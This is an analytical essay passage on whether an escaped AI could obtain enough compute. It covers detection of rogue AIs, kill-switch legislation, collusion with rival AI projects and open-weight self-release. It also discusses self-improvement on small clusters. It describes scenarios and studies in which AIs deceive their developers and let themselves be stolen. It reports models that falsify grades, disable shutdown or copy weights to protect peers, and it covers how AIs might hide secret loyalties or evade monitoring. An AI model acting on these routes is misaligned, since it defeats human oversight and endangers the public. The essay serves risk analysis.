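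In the scenario, blocking payments also works less well than the sceptics in the forum debate expect. Governments make cloud companies check their customers thoroughly, but the companies resist because rogue AIs are profitable customers. One cloud company, or one of its employees, finds Agent-2 running on its servers and sells access to the weights, fearing that the authorities would confiscate them without compensation. Many of the rogue AIs get round the new checks with the help of people they have paid, persuaded or deceived. Getting rid of all the rogue AIs would mean shutting down most data centres, which no government is willing to do, so governments concentrate on the AIs that do the most harm.

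November 2026 has passed, and nobody has reported anything close to 100,000 rogue instances. Capable open-weight models are available, and researchers have shown that some can copy themselves, so an inability to make copies is probably not the obstacle. Perhaps few people have wanted to release such an AI, or the copies they released did not earn enough to pay for their computing power. Some may also be running without anyone having recognised them.

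### Who would notice

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) asked whether outsiders could detect an escaped AI from open sources, such as public internet records, company filings and conversations that users post online. They interviewed 14 experts in AI, security and investigation, and listed 12 kinds of trace that an AI outside human control might leave. They concluded that such detection is partially feasible and worth starting now, but could not work in real time or with high confidence.

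The most relevant signs of an escaped AI are that it copies itself across servers or makes unexpected connections. Bollinger and colleagues rate detecting this as high in value but low in feasibility, unless regulators give investigators access to data that cloud companies keep private. They are more hopeful about monitoring traffic to the few companies that run frontier models for customers, because an agent that relies on such a model has to contact it for every step of its reasoning. They call this the most reliable structural detection point now available.

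That works for an agent whose model is still on its developer's servers. An AI that had taken its own weights and was running them on other chips would not need to contact the developer, so detection would fail at the best point for it when the developer had lost control of the model. The cloud company that supplied the chips might still notice something odd, but as Bollinger and colleagues point out, the companies that can see these traces are not the ones looking for dangerous AI. When an AI runs entirely on its operator's own machines, outsiders can see even less.

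The incidents of 2026 are a reason not to count on detection. Hugging Face caught the OpenAI agents largely with its own AI-based defences, and the Institute for Security and Technology notes that such a company was an unusual target. Organisations with weaker defences might have missed the intrusion. Anthropic found its own cases only when it reviewed 141,006 past test runs, about three months after the earliest case, which happened in April. Nobody was monitoring the agents in real time in any of the incidents that the Institute for Security and Technology examined, including one at the UK AI Security Institute.

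The institute had expected something like this. In April and June 2025 it held two exercises in which participants had to respond to a loss of control at a leading AI company, and it found that monitoring and response lagged well behind what AI systems could do. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) also concluded from the exercises that policymakers knew too little about what loss of control would involve. They proposed a scale of warning levels from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a failure of control that nobody can correct). The institute put the incidents of summer 2026 at level 2, which covers isolated events outside the laboratory.

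### What governments could do

If investigators found an escaped AI, they would next have to establish what it was. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants wanted very different responses, some of them incompatible, depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI acting alone. Many thought current capabilities were insufficient, and that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible because it had already spread so widely. That last judgement is partly a result of the exercise's design, since it began after the AI had spread. Participants prioritised faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, sturdier infrastructure and a response plan agreed beforehand.

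Another RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), considers the most drastic options for stopping an AI that has spread around the world and poses an imminent threat of catastrophe. It examines three measures that a government might take quickly and on its own: disabling electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, shutting down the global internet, and releasing specialised AI tools against the rogue AI. According to Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI*, all three have mixed chances of success. The internet has too many cables and alternative routes for anyone to switch it off easily, and the pulse would also wreck electronics that people depend on.

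These options are for an AI that already runs almost everywhere. Vox points out that companies already run models like Claude and ChatGPT in several data centres, so shutting down one would not stop them. But the data-centre chips that a frontier model needs are in buildings with known owners and large electricity bills, and only a small model could spread to ordinary homes. The AI that is hardest to remove would therefore be less capable, at least until small models become much better.

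A less drastic proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It would require large AI developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu pointed out that no law now guarantees that they can. The bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown in a "loss-of-control scenario". In *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, Rozen (2026) explains this as a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend.

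The AI kill switch bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in compute to train, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). If a company offers such a system to others, the bill applies only if the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. They could be fined up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules, and ten times as much for ignoring an emergency order. At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, who joins the Democratic leadership in January, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends.

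The current bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others. The break-in began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

The bill has a larger gap for an escaped AI. The power to order a shutdown would help against a sandbox escape or a rogue internal deployment, but not against a copy running on somebody else's chips. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises the same difficulty, that a model might copy itself across the internet before anyone used the switch. The fifteen days allowed for the report would also give the copies time to multiply. Their number would grow 32-fold if it doubled every three days, and more than fourfold if it doubled every week. The government would need cloud companies to find and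 switch off the copies, but the bill's duties fall on AI developers.

The Senate has not got any further. Republican John Kennedy tried to pass a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, by unanimous consent (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). A single senator can block that procedure, and Rand Paul did so on 16 September (Touchberry, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, 2026).

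## Collusion with another AI project

An escaped AI that could not rent, hijack or buy enough chips might look for another AI project that already had them, which would be the most direct way to solve its compute problem. By the rough count above, the illicit sources together might supply 237,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five American developers that Epoch AI counted, was using 620,000 at the end of 2025. A rival project also has electricity, engineers and a lawful reason to run large training jobs, so an AI working there would not need to hide from the companies that supply the chips.

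Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, had this in mind when he wrote that an escaped AI might ally with a government. In *AI 2027*, American intelligence agencies' main fear about a rogue AI is that a foreign adversary will protect it. The scenario gives DeepCent, a fictional Chinese project, 10% of the world's compute in August 2027, and OpenBrain 20%. An AI that moved from OpenBrain to DeepCent would face a compute disadvantage of two to one instead of a thousand to one.

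Collusion can take three forms, depending on what the rival's leaders know.

| Form | What the rival's leaders believe | What could ruin it for the escaped AI |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing deal | An AI has left its developer and is offering help | The leaders break their promises |
| Deception | They have obtained a useful model or method, and it has no aims of its own | Someone discovers where it came from or what it wants |
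| Alliance between AIs | Their own AI is working for them | The other AI betrays it, or people regain control of the other AI |

### What a knowing deal requires

A deal that a rival project knowingly makes with the escaped AI can work only if the rival is behind, the offer is worth the risk, the AI can reach the rival, and the AI keeps some control over what happens afterwards.

Some project is always behind, but those with the most chips tend to be close to the leader and so have the least to gain from stolen secrets. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variation on *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's two American competitors are only one month behind. A short lead can still be valuable if AI has sped up research. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent is two months behind when OpenBrain's AIs make research 25 times as fast, so the gap equals about four years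 of ordinary progress in methods.

The risk to the rival depends on who it is. A company in the same country as the leading project could face prosecution for using a stolen model. A government has less to fear from courts, but Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that a state caught attacking American AI companies faces diplomatic costs and possible retaliation. Discovery might also unite the rival's opponents. In *AI 2027*, the American government has a plan to give OpenBrain the data centres of other American companies, which would raise its share of world compute from 20% to 50%, five times the share of its rival DeepCent.

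The AI itself is another risk to the rival project, since it has already betrayed one developer. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) argues that organisations using AI in high-stakes work should treat any model as a possible insider threat. A model that has just defected warrants even more caution. Intelligence services work with human defectors, but they question them and don't give them access to the service's own secrets. A rival that treated the AI this way would learn a lot from it and give it very little compute. The governments most likely to offer more compute are those that expect to lose without the AI's help.

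An AI with internet access could contact a rival fairly easily, but an unexpected offer from a leading project's AI would look like a trap. The AI could prove its offer was genuine by giving away something valuable, but it would then have less to bargain with. Copies of the AI might also already be working inside the rival. In its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic expected some other frontier developers to use the model. Anthropic forbids customers to build competing frontier models with Claude, and it thought this would probably prevent large, lasting use for that purpose. But it admitted that it could monitor customers' use much less well than its own. Such copies could put an AI in touch with a rival, but they would not by themselves give it any of the rival's chips.

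Anthropic also judged that an escaped Opus 4.6 would have less potential to cause catastrophic harm than most of the other dangers in the report. But it was describing a model that had to pay for its compute or steal it. A host with a large cluster would change that estimate if the AI had some say in how the host used it.

### Why either side would keep its word

If the rival project knows it is dealing with an escaped AI, the most doubtful part of the deal is whether the AI could keep any control over the result. Once the rival has the weights, it can run as many copies as it likes, retrain them or confine them. The AI cannot take the weights back, and no court would enforce the deal.

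Researchers have studied a similar problem, in which a misaligned AI makes a deal with its own developer. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* starts from three reasons the political scientist James Fearon gave for why rational opponents may fight even when a bargain would leave both better off. Each side may know things the other doesn't and have reason to misrepresent them, the thing in dispute may be impossible to divide, or the sides may be unable to commit to keeping the terms. Redwood Research considers commitment the main obstacle. It suggests that developers could build trust by keeping their promises publicly and by paying money into an independent foundation that represents the AI's interests. An escaped AI and a rival couldn't use either method if they wanted to keep their deal secret.

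The order of delivery also favours the rival. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* distinguishes what a buyer can check at once from what it can check only much later. A rival could quickly find out whether a model runs or a training method works, so it would get what it wanted at the start. The AI's reward, such as continued use of the cluster, would come later, and the rival could stop it at any time. The rival, however, could not check a promise by the AI not to work against it. The people making the offer might also lack the authority to honour it. For example, a head of research could promise chips this month but could not guarantee that the government would leave the AI running next year.

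The AI might not even believe that the rival was real. Developers often test models in invented situations, and as Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* explains, this gives an AI good reason to distrust any offer. It is also unclear whether a bargain with one copy of a model would bind the others, which would matter to a rival because many other copies would still be working for the leading project.

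Even so, an escaped AI might accept poor terms because it has so little chance of succeeding alone. Suppose it values resources in proportion to their amount and has a probability *p* of getting everything it wants without help. The rival offers it a share *s* and will keep the promise with probability *q*. If a broken promise leaves the AI with nothing, the deal is better than going alone when *q* × *s* is greater than *p*. The table gives the share at which the two options are equally good.

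| AI's chance of success alone | Promise kept 10% of the time | Promise kept 50% of the time | Promise always kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| 10% | 100% | 20% | 10% |
| 50% | No share is enough | 100% | 50% |

Redwood Research is mainly interested in AIs whose chance of gaining significant control of the future is no more than about 1%. Such an AI should accept a promise that the rival project will probably break, as long as it offers more than a tenth of what the AI wants. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* considers an AI with an even chance of taking over, which would turn down anything less than half of all resources. So an escaped AI that is weak because it lacks compute would cooperate for a smaller offer, and might do so even if the rival were likely to betray it.

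This reasoning assumes that the AI has stable goals and responds to offers, and there is little evidence about whether it would. Transformer describes an experiment in which Greenblatt and Kyle Fish, who works on model welfare at Anthropic, let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it did not want to do. An objection came with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes the model chose. Claude took the offer more than 75% of the time, but the money changed its behavior no more than a chance to raise its objections with Fish did. Claude 3 Opus is an old model and the sums were small, so the result is weak evidence about how an AI that had escaped to pursue its own aims would behave.

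### Staying useful, or staying loyal to itself

The AI could protect itself by remaining useful. If it gave the rival new research every month, the rival would lose that research by breaking the deal. But if the AI kept its weights to itself, it would have to do the research on its own small cluster. If it handed them over, it could use a large cluster but would lose most of its power to withhold anything, because the rival could retrain copies until they cooperated. The copies might still do poor work on purpose, and the rival might have trouble noticing, but that threat would be weak if the rival could learn the AI's methods and then train its own model.

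More worryingly, whatever the AI hands over might stay loyal to it. Banerjee and Aarne use the term "secret loyalties" for models that keep working towards a hidden party's goals in many different situations, without needing a signal. Misaligned AIs are also among the parties they think might create such models, by interfering with a successor's training. They judged that models at the time could not do this but might soon be able to, and they consider all four main defences underdeveloped. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* adds that a whole workforce of AIs could descend from a few compromised systems. A rival that built its next model with the escaped AI's help might therefore end up serving the AI's aims even if it broke every promise it had made.

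Redwood Research gives reasons to doubt that an AI could give a rival's model secret loyalties. The AI's own developer tried to give it particular goals and failed, and the AI would have to succeed at the same task in secret, with less chance to test its results. It might not have worked out what it wanted a successor to value. A cautious rival could also limit itself to advice that its own staff could check. For an AI much better than people at alignment, secret loyalties would make it worthwhile to strike a deal with a rival that knew it was working with an AI, but such an AI would be dangerous in many other ways.

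A rival may not need a deal with an escaped AI if ordinary spying gets it the same things. In *AI 2027*, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2 without any help from the model. This is a strong objection to the idea that a rival would make concessions, but it isn't very reassuring, because a stolen AI still ends up running on the thief's chips without bargaining for them.

### An AI that lets itself be stolen

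This is central to the AI Futures Project's scenario. Agent-4, a misaligned AI at OpenBrain, expects its developer to shut it down. It considers copying itself out but keeps that as a last resort, because it would then have little compute, no alibi if caught, and no powerful allies. Chinese spies often try to steal OpenBrain's models, and Agent-4 helps run the company's security, so it lets the next attempt succeed without the spies knowing it helped.

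DeepCent's leaders tell their own AI, Deep-1, to study the stolen model carefully in case it is an American trick. But Deep-1 is also misaligned, and it already runs most of the project. It deceives the leaders and secretly agrees to work with Agent-4. The two AIs form a single organisation of several hundred thousand copies, in which each relies on the other, and China soon overtakes the United States.

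A lot has to be true for this to happen:

- Agent-4 is better than the best human experts at hacking and many other things, and has firm long-term goals that its developer did not intend.
- OpenBrain trusts it with security.
- A state with a large cluster is trying to steal it and is able to run it.
- The rival's main AI is misaligned as well, and people there hardly supervise it.
- AI progress is so fast that a few weeks of cooperation can change who is ahead.

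The two AIs are also more closely related than rivals usually would be, since Deep-1 is a retrained version of OpenBrain's stolen Agent-2.

AI Futures Project explains the alliance by mutual dependence. Each AI would do best by cooperating for as long as that helped it, then turning on the other once it could seize power alone. Neither becomes strong enough to do so, and both keep to the agreement. But Agent-4 loses its place at DeepCent within weeks. By then, an American inquiry with ambiguous results has found that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned, and Agent-4 has helped make Deep-1 nearly as capable as itself. Most Chinese experts are unsure and lean towards trusting Agent-4, but the leaders still worry about sabotage, decide they can manage without it and freeze every copy. This supports the objection that a partner may drop the AI once it has learned enough, even when the AI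 has an ally inside.

Agent-4 gets its weights out before the freeze, publishes them and offers its services to dozens of governments. The United States threatens trade restrictions against any country that runs it, and sets aside 15% of American AI compute for countries that accept inspections. More than a dozen governments refuse the inspections and knowingly begin running Agent-4, though they don't know its goals. They do so mostly because they fear permanent dependence on the United States.

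All these hosts still have much less compute than the United States, and the American AI, Elara-3, regains the lead. Agent-4 and its Chinese partner put their chance of taking over at only 10%, so they settle for a treaty that secretly promises them three quarters of outer space. Elara-3 accepts the treaty because a war would kill so many people. Agent-4 gave up its own chips, so even with a state as its host, it gets only half as much as its partner, which has more compute and the trust of a stronger government.

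The scenario's main author says these events are what he thinks is most likely to happen, and two colleagues broadly agree that they are at least plausible. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, finds the pattern of upheaval followed by a treaty a bit too fast and optimistic. The main author found it hard to say whether the treaty would hold or collapse into war, and let it hold largely because that outcome was easier to work out.

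### Two AIs that never leave home

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's Agent-5 colludes with China's DeepCent-2, though neither has escaped. Each already has most of its own project's compute and its government's trust. Their goals differ, but they agree to support each other against humans. In 2029 they arrange a peace treaty under which both countries replace their AIs with a new one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve everyone but actually serves the two AIs that designed it. Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone the following year.

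To deal with the problem of trust, the two sides in the scenario design Consensus-1 together and install it gradually on both sides' chips, each watching the other. If one side breaks the agreement when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own machines that now run Consensus-1 as well as all of its opponent's. If the sides started equal, it would have 70 units of computing power against 130. But if one side starts with twice as many chips as the other, it has the larger force until a quarter of its own chips have changed over, so the weaker side is in danger until then.

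It also assumes that the AIs know how to build a successor that will reliably keep to a treaty, which *AI 2027* describes as impossible today. The leaders on both sides have to approve a plan they cannot check. Because the two AIs already control the largest clusters in the world, the scenario is evidence about how AIs might come to trust each other, but it doesn't show how an escaped AI might make up for a lack of chips. An earlier passage explains that Agent-4 stays where it is because OpenBrain will let it design its successor as long as it seems loyal.

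No one knows whether a real AI would side with an unfamiliar AI from another company. The closest experiments are in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026), which gave eight leading models routine tasks that would lead to another AI's shutdown, such as grading its work or clearing the server that held its weights. All eight sometimes protected the other AI without being told to, by giving false grades, disabling the shutdown or copying the weights elsewhere. In some conditions, they did so in up to 99% of runs.

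A replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, found the same tendency in five of the models. But when the researchers replaced the other AI with a human employee who would lose their job, four models protected the human about as much. The behavior looks more like reluctance to harm a colleague than loyalty among AIs. It was also stronger towards colleagues with a good record of working together, which an AI from a rival company would not have. These results are a reason not to rely on one AI to police another, but only weak evidence that two AIs would conspire.

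Redwood Research expects that two misaligned AIs would probably want different things if training gives each its goals more or less at random. They would therefore have to bargain, as they do in both scenarios. A rival's AI that could bargain freely with an outsider would already have escaped its developer's supervision, so an alliance between AIs depends on a second serious failure of control, at a project with a large cluster.

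### An AI that everyone wants to run

An AI might get plenty of compute without a rival project's help if it were released as an open-weight model and hosting companies offered it to customers. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models*, accepts that frontier models are too big to hide. He guesses that one would need twenty or thirty of Nvidia's latest chips, and somebody would notice the unauthorized use of hardware worth millions of dollars. But hosting companies hurry to offer any strong new open-weight model, and such a model can attract tens of millions of users. If a leading project's model came out under the name of an unknown start-up, these companies would run it on their own chips and their customers would pay for it.

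The hosts would provide compute for their own profit, so no one would have to steal it. The AI would not need to make promises to them or trust theirs. Goedecke thinks the original developer would probably recognise its model before long but could not recall it, because someone in another country would keep hosting it even if the United States made that illegal. He thinks the hardest part would probably be getting the weights. He advises people to think twice before using a powerful model from an unknown company.

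Goedecke's argument shows how a model could come to run on a very large number of chips, but the model would not necessarily control them. Suppose hosts used 1% of the world's compute, or about 500,000 H100-equivalents, to run the model. Nearly all of that would go to customers' programming and paperwork. If the copies devoted 1% of their effort to their own aims without anyone noticing, they would have the equivalent of 5,000 chips, not much more than a small cluster. That compute would be scattered among customers, each of whom could change the model's instructions or retrain it. Goedecke also notes that the copies would not remember escaping and need not share a goal or coordinate.

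The same arithmetic looks worse if customers give the model important work. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the published copies of Agent-4 matter because governments put them in charge of weapons, and because Agent-4 has learned to keep its goals when it is retrained. A real model would also have to compete with the next good open-weight release, and its hosts might move their chips to a better model within months.

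## Whether an intelligence explosion could happen on a small cluster

An escaped AI that could not get more chips, alone or through a partner, might try to improve the software running on the ones it had. Better software would let each chip do more work, and the AI could use some of that extra work to improve the software again. A software intelligence explosion needs no new chips by definition, but most of the debate about it concerns a leading project with all its data centres. Software might improve at an accelerating rate on any number of chips and still take decades to get far on a few thousand.

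### Why fewer chips mean a slower explosion

Economists describe the feedback with a short growth model, in which *A* is the level of software, meaning the useful work that AI does per unit of compute, and *C* is the fixed amount of compute. Once AIs do all the research, total research effort is *A* × *C*, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers.

A number written λ (lambda) gives the payoff from extra effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work. Another number, β (beta), measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Putting these together gives:

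growth rate of *A* is proportional to *C*^λ × *A*^(λ − β)

Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25. When the software doubles, the number of AI researchers also doubles, which makes progress 1.41 times as fast, but new ideas become harder to find, which multiplies that speed by 0.84. Growth is then 19% faster than before, so the next doubling comes sooner. If β were 0.6, growth would slow by 7% with each doubling.

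Progress therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β, which is usually written as *r* = λ/β > 1. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) explains *r* as the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. In its example, which ignores duplicated work, the first doubling takes a month. If *r* is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last.

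The formula for *r* does not contain *C*, so in this model, if a software intelligence explosion can happen in a leading project's data centres, it can also happen on a small cluster. But a smaller *C* slows it down: with a thousandth of the compute and λ at 0.5, progress starts about 32 times slower (roughly the square root of 1,000). The small cluster then goes through the same doublings as the leading project, but each takes about 32 times as long.

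The table shows how long a 1,000-fold software improvement would take if the leading project took a month for its first doubling. Every row assumes λ is 0.5.

| *r* | Leading project | Cluster with a thousandth of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 21 months | 56 years |
| 1 | 10 months | 26 years |
| 1.2 | 8 months | 21 years |
| 2 | 5 months | 14 years |
| 3 | 4 months | 11 years |

A 1,000-fold improvement would give the cluster only the effective compute that the project had at the start. Progress on the cluster would still be slower than the project's was from that point, because the easier ideas would already have been used up. If *r* were 2, it would be 5.6 times slower.

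These times depend heavily on λ, which is hard to estimate separately from β. If λ were 0.25, the cluster would be less than six times slower than the project, and with *r* at 2 it would reach the 1,000-fold improvement in a little over three years. If λ were 1, the cluster would be 1,000 times slower. So a small cluster does relatively well if researchers in a large project mostly get in each other's way.

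The times also depend on how capable the AI is when it escapes. If it were good enough for the leading project to double its software in three days, the cluster could do so in about three months, which is faster than the whole industry managed until recently. But the project would be more than thirty doublings ahead by then if its progress had not slowed. Self-improvement on a small cluster is therefore a poor way to win a race against a project using the same methods on far more chips. It matters more if the leading projects have paused, or if the AI only needs to reach some fixed level of ability to be dangerous.

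### Whether software can improve fast enough to feed itself

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. Eth and Davidson collected estimates including 1.4 for image recognition, with a likely range of 0.8 to 2.4, and 0.8 for computer chess. After allowing for training methods and new abilities that such estimates leave out, Eth and Davidson put *r* for AI software at 1 to 4.

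All of this progress came while researchers were getting more compute each year. Eth and Davidson lowered their range to 0.5–2 for a scenario where the supply of chips stays fixed. One reason is that each increase in scale may have brought new improvements that were easy to find because nobody had worked at that scale before. They gave a 30–60% chance that an explosion would follow once AI could do all AI research, if nobody prevented it.

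That concern is greater for an escaped AI, because it would be working at a scale that human researchers passed years ago. A three-month training run on its 2,000 chips would be less than a third the size of GPT-4's in 2022. Researchers have presumably found many, though not all, of the easy improvements for runs of that size.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research shared between people and AIs. In this model, progress accelerates only if AIs keep getting more efficient at the research tasks they can already do and the share of tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking fast enough. Each requirement has its own version of *r*, and both must exceed 1. If AIs only became more efficient, they would end up waiting for people to finish the remaining tasks. If they only gained new abilities, a fixed number of AI researchers would be spread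 over more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, he uses METR's measure of the length of task that AI can complete and estimates 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. He also draws 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs, 49% of which lead to an intelligence explosion, but he warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

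This is about as likely as not for a leading project, but an escaped AI would have no human staff to do the tasks it couldn't do itself. In Tadepalli's model, total research output falls to zero if any necessary kind of task gets no work at all. That is too strict for real research, where a bad attempt at a task is often better than none. Still, an AI that could do 95% of AI research might be enormously useful to its developer but get stuck on its own. It could pay people to do the rest, but they might realise who they were working for.

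### Research needs experiments as well as ideas

In the model so far, all compute goes to running AI researchers. But the researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and on a small cluster every chip used for experiments leaves one fewer to run researchers.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity between research labour and experimental compute is above 1, enough researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, the shortage limits how far research can progress, however many researchers there are.

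Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and the two inputs have equal weight. Research output is then 1 ÷ (0.5/*L* + 0.5/*K*), where *L* is labour and *K* is compute for experiments. A company with one unit of each has an output of 1. If it adds AI researchers until it has ten units of labour, its output rises to 1.8, and with a hundred units, to 1.98. Unlimited labour would only double the original output.

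The ceiling rises steeply as the elasticity approaches 1. In the table, a pace of 1 is the company's pace before it added any AI researchers. The middle column follows Forethought's calculation, and the last column applies the same formula to a cluster with a thousandth of the company's experimental compute.

| Elasticity | Fastest possible pace at the company | Fastest possible pace on the cluster |
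|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.002 |
| 0.67 | 4 | 0.004 |
| 0.71 | 6 | 0.006 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 0.03 |
| 0.87 | 102 | 0.1 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 | 1 |

If the elasticity is below about 0.91, even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers on the cluster would make slower progress than the company's human staff did with a thousand times as many chips.

Estimates from other industries imply ceilings between 2 and about 100 for a company that keeps its compute fixed. Forethought doubts that they apply to AI research. Economists usually measured them where the ratio of labour to equipment changed only about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by many powers of ten. The estimates also cover adding more workers, but not making every worker smarter or faster. Forethought finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. It gives a 10–40% chance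 that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year.

That forecast is for AI research in general, on today's large clusters. At an elasticity of 0.83, the formula that gives a leading project a 32-fold speedup gives the small cluster 3% of the old human pace.

These ceilings assume a fixed number of experiments. Forethought's most persuasive objection is that the number would grow, because when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given kind. Better software then increases both labour and experiments, so the condition for an explosion no longer depends on the elasticity, and progress accelerates whenever *r* is above 1, as before. On this view the cluster's ceiling would rise as its software improved, though the cluster would still start with a thousandth of the experiments.

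Sceptics answer that useful experiments have to be close in size to the largest models, which grow as the software improves. Forethought replies that if this were true, progress should have slowed over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so fewer experiments near their size were possible each year. Eth and Davidson add that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

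That last example is encouraging for someone with a thousandth of the chips, but OpenAI was predicting how its existing methods would perform at a larger scale, and it had the chips to check. Finding new methods is harder, especially since some of the most valuable past methods gave their full benefit only in large runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

### One dataset, two answers

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity at AI companies instead of using estimates from factories. They gathered 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. If companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, this would suggest that compute can readily replace people.

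When Whitfill and Wu counted raw compute, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, high enough that a shortage of chips need not prevent an explosion. They got −0.10 when they instead counted experiments near the size of each company's largest models, each of which had come to require more compute. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

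With an elasticity below 1, Whitfill and Wu's model produces an explosion only if progress would also accelerate with a fixed number of human researchers, which they find fairly implausible. In this version, better software does not reduce the compute that experiments need relative to the largest models, so Forethought's objection does not help the case for an explosion.

The data are too weak to show which version is correct. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, and had to guess some of the salaries and chip types. The raw-compute version relies less on doubtful data. But if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, and the answer changed completely. This is a reason to lean slightly towards the pessimistic result.

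Under the pessimistic result, progress depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest model that the researchers want to build. An AI that only tried to improve models it could train on 2,000 chips could run about as many of these experiments as a leading project runs at its own scale. The experiments would be sound, but they would study models much weaker than the AI itself.

To benefit fully from better training methods, the AI would have to train a successor. A run that takes three months on 100,000 chips would take 12.5 years on 2,000. The AI could cut this to three months by making training 50 times as efficient, but matching the original schedule would use up the whole gain. Eth and Davidson suggest that a leading project, by contrast, could use a 30-fold gain to make training three times as fast and still have a tenfold gain left for a more capable model.

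An escaped AI would therefore probably rely on improvements that leave most of its weights unchanged. It could fine-tune itself, write better instructions for its copies, or improve the programs that let them use tools and divide up work. Eth and Davidson think such methods could keep producing substantial gains without large experiments. It is unclear how much these methods could improve a model of fixed size.

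### The brain in the box

The human brain is the best evidence that a small cluster has enough hardware. It runs on about 20 watts, while 2,000 H100-equivalents draw a little over 2 megawatts, enough to power about 100,000 brains. Eth and Davidson cite estimates that the brain does around 10^15 operations a second, roughly as many as one H100. Over thirty years of learning, that comes to about 10^24 operations, which a cluster of 2,000 chips could do in two weeks.

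By early 2025, the largest training runs used close to 10^26 operations, a hundred times as many. If somebody found a way for AI to learn as efficiently as people do, the shortage of chips would matter much less.

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects that a small cluster could be enough for an intelligence explosion. He argues that the human cortex is more or less one learning algorithm repeated many times, and that this algorithm must be fairly simple because the design of the whole brain fits into the genome. The same design let people invent farming, computers and rockets without any change to the brain. Byrnes thinks someone will eventually discover a similar algorithm for machines, which could then be trained and run at human level on something like one gaming GPU.

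He also expects that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take very little research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. In *AI 2027*, the same progress takes millions of person-years. If he is right, governments could not prevent superintelligence by watching large data centres, because tens of thousands of groups around the world would have enough hardware to build it. He calls this scenario a "brain in a box in a basement".

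Byrnes's argument is better support for the claim that small clusters in general could be dangerous than for the claim that an escaped language model would be. He thinks that language models are the wrong kind of AI and will never reach superintelligence, and that they will help find the new algorithm only as other research tools do. He estimated that its discovery was probably 5 to 25 years away. An escaped language model could use this route only if he is right about the brain and wrong about language models.

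A commenter on the essay raises the most serious difficulty, which is that the first version of a new algorithm will be inefficient and so will work first on the largest clusters. The commenter expects someone with a much bigger cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. Early versions might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime of learning. A project with 2 million chips could supply that in two weeks, but one with 2,000 chips would need about 40 years.

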